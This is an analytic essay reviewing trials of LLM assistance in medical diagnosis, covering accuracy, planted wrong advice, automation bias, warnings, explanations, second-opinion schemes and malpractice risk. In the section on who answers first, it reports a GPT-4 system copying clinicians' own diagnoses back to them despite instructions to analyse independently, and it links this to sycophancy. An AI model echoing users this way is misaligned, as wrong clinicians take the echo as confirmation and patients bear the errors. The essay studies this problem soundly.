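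Saving almost two minutes per case would be valuable in a busy clinic if accuracy stayed the same. But a rough calculation from the published percentages suggests that the software could have raised top-1 accuracy by about 10 points or lowered it by slightly more. Both groups also got about two thirds of the cases wrong. Among users of the software, average confidence rose from 39 to 57 percent, faster than accuracy did. Doctors who quickly reach a wrong answer and feel sure of it may not use the time saved to reconsider.

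The time saving may not apply to other tools or users. Some of the same researchers found almost the reverse in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025). Students with an LLM were more accurate than both the model alone and students with conventional resources, but they took 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for the conventional group. The Spanish doctors' consultations lasted about 11 percent longer with the assistant, and neither the 2024 American trial nor the Pakistani one found a clear difference in time. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies and found no overall time saving.

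### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | Participants | Model | Training | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 50 US physicians | GPT-4 | None | Conventional resources | +2 points, not significant |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | 50 US physicians | GPT-4 | None | Own earlier answers | +18 points for both patients |
| Everett and colleagues | 70 US physicians | GPT-4 with set instructions | Short demonstration | One group's answers before AI | +7 and +10 points |
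| Pakistani trial | 60 physicians | GPT-4o | 20 hours, both groups | Conventional resources | +27.5 points |
| Three-country trial | 249 physicians | GPT-4o | None registered | No online resources | +15.1 (Kenya), +7.9 (Indonesia), +1.4 (Netherlands, not significant) |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 13 Spanish family doctors | Assistant using GPT-4o | 30-minute introduction | No outside resources | +12.3 points in top-3 accuracy |
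| ALLIANCE | 82 physicians in Germany and Norway | Prof. Valmed | None registered | Anything except LLMs | No gain in top-1 accuracy, 112 seconds faster |

Some of these points measure the share of a total score and others measure the share of diagnoses that were correct, so a gain of 12 in one row isn't necessarily larger than a gain of 10 in another.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how much better the model was than the doctors to begin with. In Pakistan, GPT-4o alone scored about 39 points higher than physicians without it, and physicians with access gained 27.5 points, or about 70 percent of that gap. In ALLIANCE the software did no better than the doctors, so they had little to gain by following it. The pattern in the three-country trial would fit this explanation if Kenyan doctors started furthest behind the model and Dutch doctors closest to it. The earlier paper on that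 trial does report that access narrowed the performance gap between the two countries.

Everett and colleagues found a clear gain, while the 2024 trial did not. GPT-4 outscored the physicians by about 12 points in Everett and colleagues' trial and 16 in the 2024 trial, so the size of its lead can't explain the difference. Clinicians closed more than half of that gap in the newer trial, compared with about an eighth in 2024. Chance is a plausible explanation, as are better instructions, a display that pointed out disagreements and greater familiarity with AI, but no trial in the table varied just one of those three factors.

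The benefit of an LLM also depends partly on what the comparison group could look up, since an LLM has less to add for a doctor who already has a good reference. However, the Pakistani physicians gained most even though their comparison group could use conventional resources, and the Dutch physicians gained little over a comparison group that had no such resources.

LLMs may also help doctors more with deciding what to do than with diagnosis. In the three-country trial, scores for treatment and follow-up rose by 27.3 points in Kenya, 15.7 in Indonesia and 12.3 in the Netherlands, where diagnosis had hardly improved. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* tested 92 physicians on such decisions. Those with GPT-4 did significantly better than those with conventional resources alone, whereas the 2024 diagnostic trial found no significant improvement.

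Current models are far stronger than GPT-4o, and the gap between their scores and most doctors' would probably be larger on cases like these. Doctors using the models would close most of that gap if the Pakistani results held. If the 2024 American results held instead, they would close very little of it, and a hospital that bought a better model would mainly widen the gap between the tool's score and its doctors' scores.

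## Experiments in which the AI's advice is wrong

Doctors who follow a strong model more often will usually become more accurate, but they will also accept some of its mistakes. The European Union's AI Act relies on people to catch these mistakes. In high-risk fields such as healthcare, the Act requires a person to oversee the system's output and accept or reject it, as Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) note in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. A good model's errors are too rare and scattered to study easily, so researchers studying how well doctors catch them often write the wrong advice themselves.

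### Errors planted in half of the cases

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment with incorrect AI advice that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's group in Lahore ran with 44 physicians in the summer of 2025. The same group ran the Pakistani trial of GPT-4o. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to judge a model's output. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases, could use conventional resources, and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations.

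Half the physicians, chosen at random, received the model's original recommendations. The other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, calls these errors "subtle yet clinically significant" and says trained doctors should be able to identify them.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
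|---|---|---|---|
| Overall diagnostic score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, but the two groups got different advice on only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, then on the cases with flawed advice the overall score would have fallen by about 28 points and the top-diagnosis score by about 37.

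The effect was probably even larger on physicians who read the flawed advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the advice did not affect the others, the top-diagnosis score on flawed cases fell by roughly 52 points among those who read it. This estimate is rough, but it makes it hard to believe that a 20-hour course prepares doctors to supervise a model safely. The course may still have helped, but the trial could not measure this because it included no untrained physicians for comparison.

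The scoring suited the purpose better than in the earlier GPT-4 trials, where a physician could miss the diagnosis and still score 89 percent. *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) planned to give two points for the best final diagnosis. MedPath's copy of the plan gives 18, compared with three points for listing three plausible diagnoses. The heavier weight makes the overall score more sensitive to errors that mislead physicians about the final diagnosis. It doesn't affect the top-diagnosis percentage, because a reasonable alternative earns half marks under either scheme.

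### What a group without AI would have shown

Both groups in Lahore had AI advice, so the gap between them mixes two different effects. Wrong advice can lead physicians away from a diagnosis they would have reached alone. It also takes the place of right advice that would have corrected their mistakes. On the flawed cases:

(score with right advice − score with wrong advice) = (score with right advice − score without AI) + (score without AI − score with wrong advice)

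The first bracket on the right-hand side is lost help and the second is harm. Suppose physicians scored 90 percent on these cases with correct advice and 53 percent with wrong advice. If they would have scored 85 percent without AI, wrong advice lowered their score by 32 points. If they would have scored 55 percent, it lowered their score by only 2 points, and the other 35 points of the gap are help they never received. A third group without AI would have shown which estimate is closer to the truth.

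Physicians with GPT-4o scored 71.4 percent in the same group's earlier trial and 84.9 percent in this one, so the cases or the marking probably differed too much to compare scores across the two trials. Physicians without AI scored 42.6 percent in the earlier trial, and those who received bad advice on half their cases scored 73.3 percent in this one, but that gap is weak evidence that even very unreliable advice is better than none.

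*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main hospital training to answer 25 exam questions with correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy* (Solan, 2026) reports that accuracy was 23 percent with correct explanations, 21 percent with none and 9 percent with misleading ones. Most of the 14-point gap between correct and misleading explanations therefore came from the harm done by the misleading ones, which lowered accuracy by 12 points compared with no explanations.

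That split probably wouldn't apply to qualified doctors. Such exam questions typically offer four or five options, so the students without help did little better than guessing. The small benefit from correct explanations is also strange. Among students with misleading explanations, 70 percent of the wrong answers were the option the explanation supported, or about 64 percent of all their answers. Students who follow explanations that readily should have gained far more than 2 points from correct ones. Perhaps the correct explanations pointed less plainly to an option. The trial is therefore weak evidence that correct advice can't help beginners, though it is good evidence that plausible wrong advice can harm them.

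The students' confidence did not indicate whether their answers were correct. On a three-point scale, it averaged 1.42 without explanations and about 1.9 with either kind. Students with misleading explanations were about as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones, so a supervisor who only asked how certain they were would not detect the errors. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, point out that the students were unsupervised and the test setting was artificial.

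Experienced doctors may be less easily swayed by wrong advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63 percent as unremarkable without AI but only 23 percent with it. That share fell from 60 to 47 percent among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 percent among very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so wrong marks may influence very experienced readers too.

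Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes another experiment, in which physicians resisted wrong advice better than laypeople did but deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. By contrast, AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that a systematically biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy from its baseline to 61.7 percent. The physicians in Lahore were also fully qualified. A medical degree therefore gives some protection at best, and long practice with the specific task probably gives more.

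### From susceptibility to net harm

A hospital needs to know whether a tool corrects more diagnoses than it spoils. Both numbers depend on how often the doctor switches to the AI's answer:

gains = (cases where the doctor is wrong) × (share of those where the AI is right) × (share of those where the doctor switches)

losses = (cases where the doctor is right) × (share of those where the AI is wrong) × (share of those where the doctor switches)

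The net effect of the AI's advice is the number of diagnoses it corrects minus the number it makes wrong. Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 700 of 1,000 cases. The AI is right in half of the 300 cases the doctor gets wrong, and the doctor accepts its answer in 60 percent of those, which adds 300 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 90 correct diagnoses. The AI is wrong in a tenth of the 700 cases the doctor gets right, and the doctor accepts its answer in 40 percent of those, which loses 700 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 28. The doctor ends up with 762 correct diagnoses, 62 more than when working alone.

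Now suppose researchers make the advice wrong in half of all cases, whether or not the doctor would have been right. If the doctor's habits stay the same, the gains are still 90, but the losses become 700 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 140, so the doctor makes 50 fewer correct diagnoses than without the AI.

| Advice the doctor receives | Gained | Lost | Correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 700 |
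| From the AI as it is | 90 | 28 | 762 |
| Wrong in half of all cases | 90 | 140 | 650 |
| Always right | 180 | 0 | 880 |

A trial designed like the one in Lahore would compare the last two rows and find a gap of 23 percentage points. Only 5 of those points are harm compared with having no AI, and the other 18 are the benefit of perfect advice. In the same example, the actual tool would be beneficial. The 14-point difference in Lahore therefore measures how susceptible physicians are to bad advice, not how many patients would get a worse diagnosis if a clinic started using GPT-4o.

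Planted errors also occur in different cases from a real model's errors. The same cases tend to be hard for both doctors and models, as the Human Dx studies found, so many of a real model's errors occur in cases where the doctor was already wrong. An experimenter can plant an error in an easy case that both would have got right, where the advice can turn a doctor's right answer into a wrong one.

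Some studies use an AI's real output, without planted errors, and count how often it helps or misleads doctors. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, trainee doctors read children's X-rays with and without AI. Without it, they diagnosed 87.5 percent of patients correctly. The AI led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1 percent of patients and to abandon a right one in 1.5 percent, a net gain of 2.6 points. At these rates, in every 1,000 children, doctors using the AI would correct 41 of about 125 mistakes and make 15 new ones.

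*Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* reports a similar trade-off when doctors used an LLM, DeepSeek-R1, to help classify fatty deposits in neck arteries from written scan reports. With its help, junior doctors made their most common mistake 21 times instead of 88, but 33 of their 800 readings (4.1 percent) went from right to wrong. Most of these new errors involved neighbouring categories, typically where the report was ambiguous or the boundary between two types was unclear. Doctors would find such errors harder to catch than obvious ones, though some may also do less harm.

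The formula also gives a break-even point, the error rate at which advice stops helping. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed constant, the AI could be wrong on about 74 percent of images before it lowered accuracy overall. For students, who gained 13.0 points from right advice and lost 9.6 from wrong advice, the limit would be about 58 percent. Both limits look implausibly high, because people would surely stop listening to a tool that was wrong most of the time. They do show that advice can improve overall accuracy even if it is sometimes wrong.

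In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then ranked possible diagnoses for one case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, got worse for 26 and stayed the same for 94.

Every student had the chatbot, so some may have improved or slipped only because they thought again. The weakest students gained most, which could mean that the chatbot helped them or that some had been unlucky the first time. Hayden and colleagues found that students whose accuracy changed, for better or worse, rated the AI's influence higher than the other students did. They take this as a sign that students couldn't reliably tell good influence from bad. They may be right, but a student who changes a ranking after reading a chatbot's answer could accurately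 call the chatbot influential without knowing whether the change was an improvement. Asking students whether the AI had helped would have been a more direct test.

### When errors become rare

The example above assumes that doctors accept the same share of wrong advice however often it comes, which is doubtful. A physician who spots a mistake in the second of six cases has reason to check the next four. In a clinic, the tool might give sound advice for weeks before it makes a serious mistake, and by then the doctor may have stopped checking. An experiment with many errors could therefore exaggerate the total harm from a tool while understating the chance that a doctor accepts any one error.

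An older experiment with radiologists imitated this build-up of trust. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard grade for what a mammogram shows. The researchers had chosen the suggestions, but the radiologists believed they came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms the radiologists graded correctly.

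| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists, who mostly resisted wrong suggestions better than the others, graded fewer than half of those mammograms correctly. Like the Lahore result, these gaps are ambiguous because they compare grading under right and wrong suggestions without showing how the radiologists would have graded the mammograms alone. The experiment also can't show how much starting with ten correct suggestions contributed, because no radiologists started with a mixture of right and wrong ones.

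A more accurate AI can lead doctors to abandon fewer correct diagnoses, even if they catch a smaller share of its errors. In the earlier example, the AI gave wrong advice in 70 of the 700 cases that the doctor had right, and the doctor accepted 28 of those errors. If a better model were wrong in only 7 of the 700, but the doctor had come to trust it and accepted 90 percent of its errors, about 6 correct diagnoses would be lost instead of 28. Patients as a group would be safer, although the doctor would give little protection to the few whose cases the AI got wrong.

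That calculation treats all mistakes as equal. The better model could do more harm if its six errors are missed heart attacks and most of the other model's 28 are confusions between two mild skin conditions. Current models make far fewer mistakes on written cases than GPT-4o, so experiments with errors in half the cases are becoming less like practice. A more realistic experiment would give each doctor perhaps a hundred cases, with serious errors in two or three. It would be expensive, since 50 doctors would review 5,000 cases but see only 100 to 150 errors.

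### Whether doctors learn from their patients' results

Doctors could in principle discover a tool's errors by noticing what happens to their patients. Vinas and colleagues tested this in two online experiments in which an AI's labels were wrong and the screen showed evidence against them. The participants, who said they were doctors, came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. After excluding people who failed attention checks, the researchers had 105 participants in the first experiment and 118 in the second.

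The participants imagined treating a fictitious rare disease, Lyndsay syndrome, with a drug still under development. They saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, participants decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, they rated from 0 to 100 how well the drug worked for each type of patient.

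The labels did not predict how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, the drug raised the chance of recovery from 20 to 70 percent for everyone, so the correct rating was 50 for both types. In the second, 70 percent of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Drug that works | Drug that does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
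| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

If the patients had been real, the false labels would have left about five more of them ill. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 patients labelled "highly sensitive" in the first experiment would have recovered, compared with about 14 of the 30 others.

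Vinas and colleagues conclude that the physicians failed to learn from evidence that contradicted the AI. Another explanation for the first experiment's result is that many of them had collected too little evidence. On average, they left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they could hardly tell how many would have recovered without the drug. They saw 70 percent of treated patients recover and gave the drug an average rating of 69.5. They left about 13 of the "low sensitivity" patients untreated, which allowed a fair comparison, and their average rating of 51 was almost exactly right. The AI's "highly sensitive" label thus discouraged the doctors from collecting the evidence that could have corrected it.

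A lack of evidence can't explain the physicians' error in the second experiment. They treated about 11 "low sensitivity" patients and left about 19 untreated, and the two groups recovered at the same rate. The physicians still gave the useless drug an average rating of 47. But people also tend to credit useless treatments when no AI is involved, especially if most patients recover anyway, so the labels can explain only about 20 points of the error, the difference between the two types of patient.

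The experiments also don't show that doctors trust an AI's label more than anyone else's, because no group received the same labels from a human specialist. In 2025 Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among ordinary internet users when the labels weren't presented as an AI's work. In the first experiment, the physicians' attitudes to AI and how reliable they thought this one was made no clear difference to how they used the drug. A hospital therefore probably couldn't identify its over-reliant doctors with a questionnaire about AI.

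Vinas and colleagues acknowledge a more charitable reading. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these doctors knew nothing about the disease, the drug or how the AI had been tested. Deferring to the label was sensible for the first few patients, but this reasoning is a weaker defence of the final ratings, which the doctors gave after seeing 60 results.

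Doctors in practice have far more information about their patients than a label and would have other reasons to question it. They also get much poorer feedback. Results may arrive weeks later or go to another clinic, and a doctor may see only a few patients a year with a given disease. If physicians missed a false pattern in 60 immediate results, an individual doctor is unlikely to notice a tool's rare errors from memory. To find those errors, someone would have to compare the tool's advice with the outcomes of many doctors' patients, including patients whose doctors rejected the advice.

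## What makes clinicians check advice or accept it

Doctors rarely see enough of a tool's mistakes to learn where it fails, so researchers have looked for other ways to make them check wrong advice without rejecting correct advice. Some methods add a warning or an explanation, while others change who answers first or who settles a disagreement. Fear of a lawsuit may also affect how doctors treat advice.

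### A traffic light beside the advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested warnings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, after finding in an earlier trial that training in AI did not prevent errors. The new trial had much the same design, with 72 AI-trained physicians and serious errors planted in ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for three of the six cases. One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw a confidence rating for each case, with a red, orange or green light, and ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes.

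Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, planted errors lowered scores by 14 points, so the warnings may have prevented about half of that loss. This comparison is rough because the earlier trial used GPT-4o, and the interval ranges from almost no benefit to preventing nearly all of the loss. The 7.6-point difference is an average over all six cases, so it could reflect physicians rejecting more wrong advice, accepting more correct advice, or both.

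The light gave physicians information about the case as well as a reason to pay attention. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each gave a confidence rating for the recommendation, and the average set the colour. Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange that it was above this but below 100 percent, and green that it was 100 percent. Physicians with the light therefore received assessments from two extra models, plus a second assessment from the model that had given the advice. To measure the effect of the prompt to pay attention alone, the trial would have needed a group that saw a general warning and no light.

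One low rating is often enough to turn the light red. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90 percent and the three models' ratings were 95, 95 and 60, their average would be 83 and the light would be red. But if all three models make the same mistake, the light is orange or green, and the wrong advice looks safer than it would without a light. Suppose doctors accept 40 percent of wrong advice when there is no light, 20 percent when it is red and 60 percent when it is green. If the light is red for four fifths of the errors and green for the rest, doctors accept 28 percent of the wrong advice. If it is red for only half of the errors and green for the rest, they accept 40 percent, the same as with no light.

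Shared mistakes are probably more common in practice than they were in this trial. The researchers planted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was rating advice it might never have given. In a clinic it would be rating its own mistakes, and the Human Dx cases showed that models tend to agree with one another when they are wrong.

A larger share of red lights would also be false alarms in a clinic. If the light turns red for 80 percent of wrong advice and 10 percent of right advice, and half the advice is wrong, as in the trial, about 89 percent of red lights mark wrong advice. If only 5 percent of the advice is wrong, about 30 percent do. Doctors who keep finding nothing wrong after a red light may start to ignore it.

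### Who answers first

The trial by Everett and colleagues tested a specially instructed version of GPT-4 with 70 clinicians, comparing its use before and after they had written their own answer. In the AI-first group, clinicians read the model's five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before answering. In the clinician-first group, they answered using conventional resources, then pasted the case and their answer into the system. After reading its analysis and critique, they had to revise or keep their answer.

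The AI-first group's lead in final scores, 85 percent to 82, could easily be due to chance (interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). The trial had enough cases to detect a gap of 10 points but too few to detect a gap of 3. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group was 8.9 points ahead (interval 1.1 to 16).

Everett and colleagues suspect that clinicians find the model's answer more persuasive when they haven't yet committed to their own. That would have raised scores in this trial, because the model alone outscored clinicians working without it, but it would lower them on cases the model got wrong. Since the trial had no planted errors, it can't show whether the AI-first group was recognizing good advice or simply following the model.

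There is clearer evidence that clinicians influenced the model. The model had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the clinician's answer. To check whether it did, the researchers compared clinicians' first answers to 29 cases with the model's lists from both groups. The model's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when it had seen the clinician's answer, and in 3 percent when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52 and 24 percent.

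This undermines the purpose of a second opinion, because a clinician who is wrong may get the same wrong diagnosis back and take it as confirmation. In the clinician-first group, 97 percent said that seeing the model's recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses, and some of that confidence may have come from the model repeating what they had told it. Everett and colleagues link the copying to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which can arise when developers train a model on answers that people like.

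The copying should be easy to prevent. The software could send the model only the case, store its analysis, and show it to the clinician after they have answered. Never sending the clinician's view is much stronger protection than telling the model to ignore it. Answering first would also help doctors, who deferred more in Columbia's experiment when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming a view. Accuracy might fall slightly if the AI-first group's lead on final diagnoses and next steps was real, and each case may take longer. Clinicians who answered first and followed the instructions spent about a minute and a half more per case than the AI-first group.

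### Showing the model's reasons

An explanation could in principle help a doctor catch a bad recommendation by revealing reasoning that doesn't fit the patient. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), before LLMs were common in clinics. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

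Clinicians were right about 73 percent of the time without AI. Predictions from an ordinary model, shown with explanations, raised their accuracy by 4.4 points. When the researchers made the model systematically biased, its predictions alone lowered accuracy to 61.7 percent, 11.3 points lower than without AI. AuntMinnieEurope reported that accuracy was 63.9 percent when the biased model's predictions came with explanations, but the difference of about two points was not statistically significant. Even if that difference was real, the explanations prevented only about a fifth of the loss in accuracy.

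LLMs can explain their advice in ordinary sentences, which doctors may find easier to check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work without an LLM or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's errors in the advice.

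| Advice from GPT-4 | Model's first diagnosis correct | Gain over no LLM (95% interval) | Wrong diagnosis followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot the model's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a diagnosis alone. They also followed a correct diagnosis 94 percent of the time when the reasoning behind it was wrong, slightly more often than when the reasoning was right. If they had been checking the steps closely, they should have followed it less often when the reasoning was wrong.

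Part of the gain came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its diagnoses more accurate. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for this. But the advantage disappeared on cases where all three kinds of advice were right or all three were wrong. On those cases, radiologists scored 94 percent with the reasoning and 96 percent with the list. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the kind of advice mattered most.

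The result for the list of five is more worrying for diagnostic platforms because they usually provide a ranked list. These radiologists mostly accepted the list's first diagnosis when it was wrong, even though a list should remind doctors of alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors can mistake the five conditions for a complete set and stop looking for others. The evidence is thin, since the first diagnosis was wrong in only seven cases, and those errors may have been especially convincing. GPT-4 made fewer mistakes with the other two kinds of advice, and not always on the same cases.

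The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It adds that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. A platform might therefore do better to show the test result or guideline that would settle the question than to add another paragraph of reasoning.

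### Asking a second doctor only on disagreement

All of these methods leave one doctor to decide whether to trust the AI. The hybrid confirmation tree removes that decision. A doctor and an AI each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second doctor gives the final answer.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, give a formula for its accuracy on yes-or-no questions. If each doctor is right with probability d, the AI is right with probability m, and their errors are independent:

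accuracy = d × m + d² × (1 − m) + (1 − d) × m × d

The first term covers cases where the first doctor and the AI are both right. In the second, both doctors are right and the AI is wrong, and in the third, the AI and the second doctor are right and the first doctor is wrong. If each doctor is right 70 percent of the time and the AI is right 80 percent of the time, the tree is right in 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 82.6 percent of cases, compared with 78.4 percent for a vote among three such doctors. The tree also uses fewer doctors, an average of 1.38 per case, because the first doctor and the AI disagree in only 38 percent of cases. A vote that calls the third doctor only when the first two disagree uses an average of 2.42.

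The researchers tried the method on six existing collections of human and machine judgements, including two on skin cancer. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a three-person vote and needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgements, but it was less accurate than the machine alone in all six collections. People and machines tended to make the same errors, so each could correct fewer of the other's.

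A very accurate AI makes this problem worse, because the tree lets two less accurate physicians overrule it. On the *New England Journal* cases where MAI-DxO was right 83 percent of the time and physicians 36 percent, the tree would be right in only about 51 percent of cases, even if their errors were unrelated. At least one person would have independently reached every final answer, which may matter for legal or ethical reasons, but patients would get more wrong diagnoses than if the AI decided alone.

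The more relevant comparison for most clinics is with a doctor who sees the AI's advice and then decides. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Beyond AI advice*, using ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. Four datasets were medical, two of dermatologists judging skin lesions and two of doctors looking for growths during colonoscopies. The rest covered tasks such as detecting fake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 points on average (interval 3.73 to 5.27), and needed the second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

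It did better because people were too reluctant to change their minds.

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Person who saw the AI's advice | Second person in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right (21% of all cases) | Switched to the right answer in 34% | Gave the right answer in 71% |
| AI was wrong (13% of all cases) | Kept the right answer in 80% | Gave the right answer in 47% |

In every 100 decisions, the tree therefore got about 8 more right where the AI was correct and about 4 fewer where it was wrong. People who saw the advice accepted 34 percent of the right advice they disagreed with and 20 percent of the wrong advice, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling the two apart. They erred mainly by relying on the AI too little, whereas most of the radiologists in the mammogram experiment accepted wrong suggestions. The tree lets more AI errors through, so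 a hospital that adopts it to protect patients from those errors might be disappointed. It improves decisions overall when the AI is right much more often than it is wrong, as in these collections, where the AI was right 77 percent of the time.

The tree's benefit depends heavily on the choice of second doctor. In the five collections where the same people had answered with and without advice, the least accurate third did 17 points better in the tree than with AI advice if a high performer broke the ties, but about a point worse if a low performer did. A clinic could therefore let junior doctors answer first and save its senior doctors for disagreements. Adding explanations to the advice gave dermatologists no gain over plain advice, while the tree added 3 points.

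These results come from a computer pairing up stored answers. A real second doctor would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, which might make them more careful or tempt them to guess which one was right. The questions also had only two possible answers. On a diagnostic platform, two doctors and an AI could name three different diseases, and the software would need a rule for whether "sleep apnea" and "obstructive sleep apnea" count as agreement. Berger and colleagues expect the method to work for open-ended questions too, but they haven't tested this. When the first doctor and the AI agree on a wrong answer, the tree can't catch the error because nobody else looks at the case.

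### The threat of a lawsuit

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), published by Axios in November, reported that doctors may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit if they disagreed with an AI. The finding comes from an experiment that Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025. Members of the public acted as jurors in invented lawsuits.

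Participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed, which left the patient with irreversible brain damage, or a lung cancer, which killed the patient. Some read that the radiologist had used no AI, some that the AI had also missed the abnormality, and some that the AI had flagged it but the radiologist had disagreed. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, two further groups also learned the AI's error rates: 1 percent of its "nothing found" results were wrong, and half of its warnings were false alarms.

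2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the share who sided with the patient's side.

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| No AI | 56.3% | 64–65% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 64–65% |
| AI missed it too, with its 1% error rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |

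Participants judged the radiologist considerably more harshly when the AI had caught the abnormality. When the AI had missed it too, this gave the radiologist little or no protection unless participants also learned how rarely the AI missed abnormalities. In that case, they seem to have concluded that the abnormality was hard to see. Telling participants the AI's error rates also helped radiologists who had disagreed with it. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says the rates made the results "more radiologist friendly".

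The Axios headline is broader than the finding. The study measured how jurors judge a radiologist after a mistake, and in every version the mistake harmed the patient. It didn't include doctors who rightly overruled an AI, who would have little reason to be in court, or doctors who harmed a patient by following bad advice. If AI helps radiologists make fewer mistakes, they could lose fewer cases overall even if they are more likely to lose each one. If every missed bleed went to trial, ten with a 56 percent chance of losing would mean 5.6 losses on average, and six with a 73 percent chance would mean 4.4.

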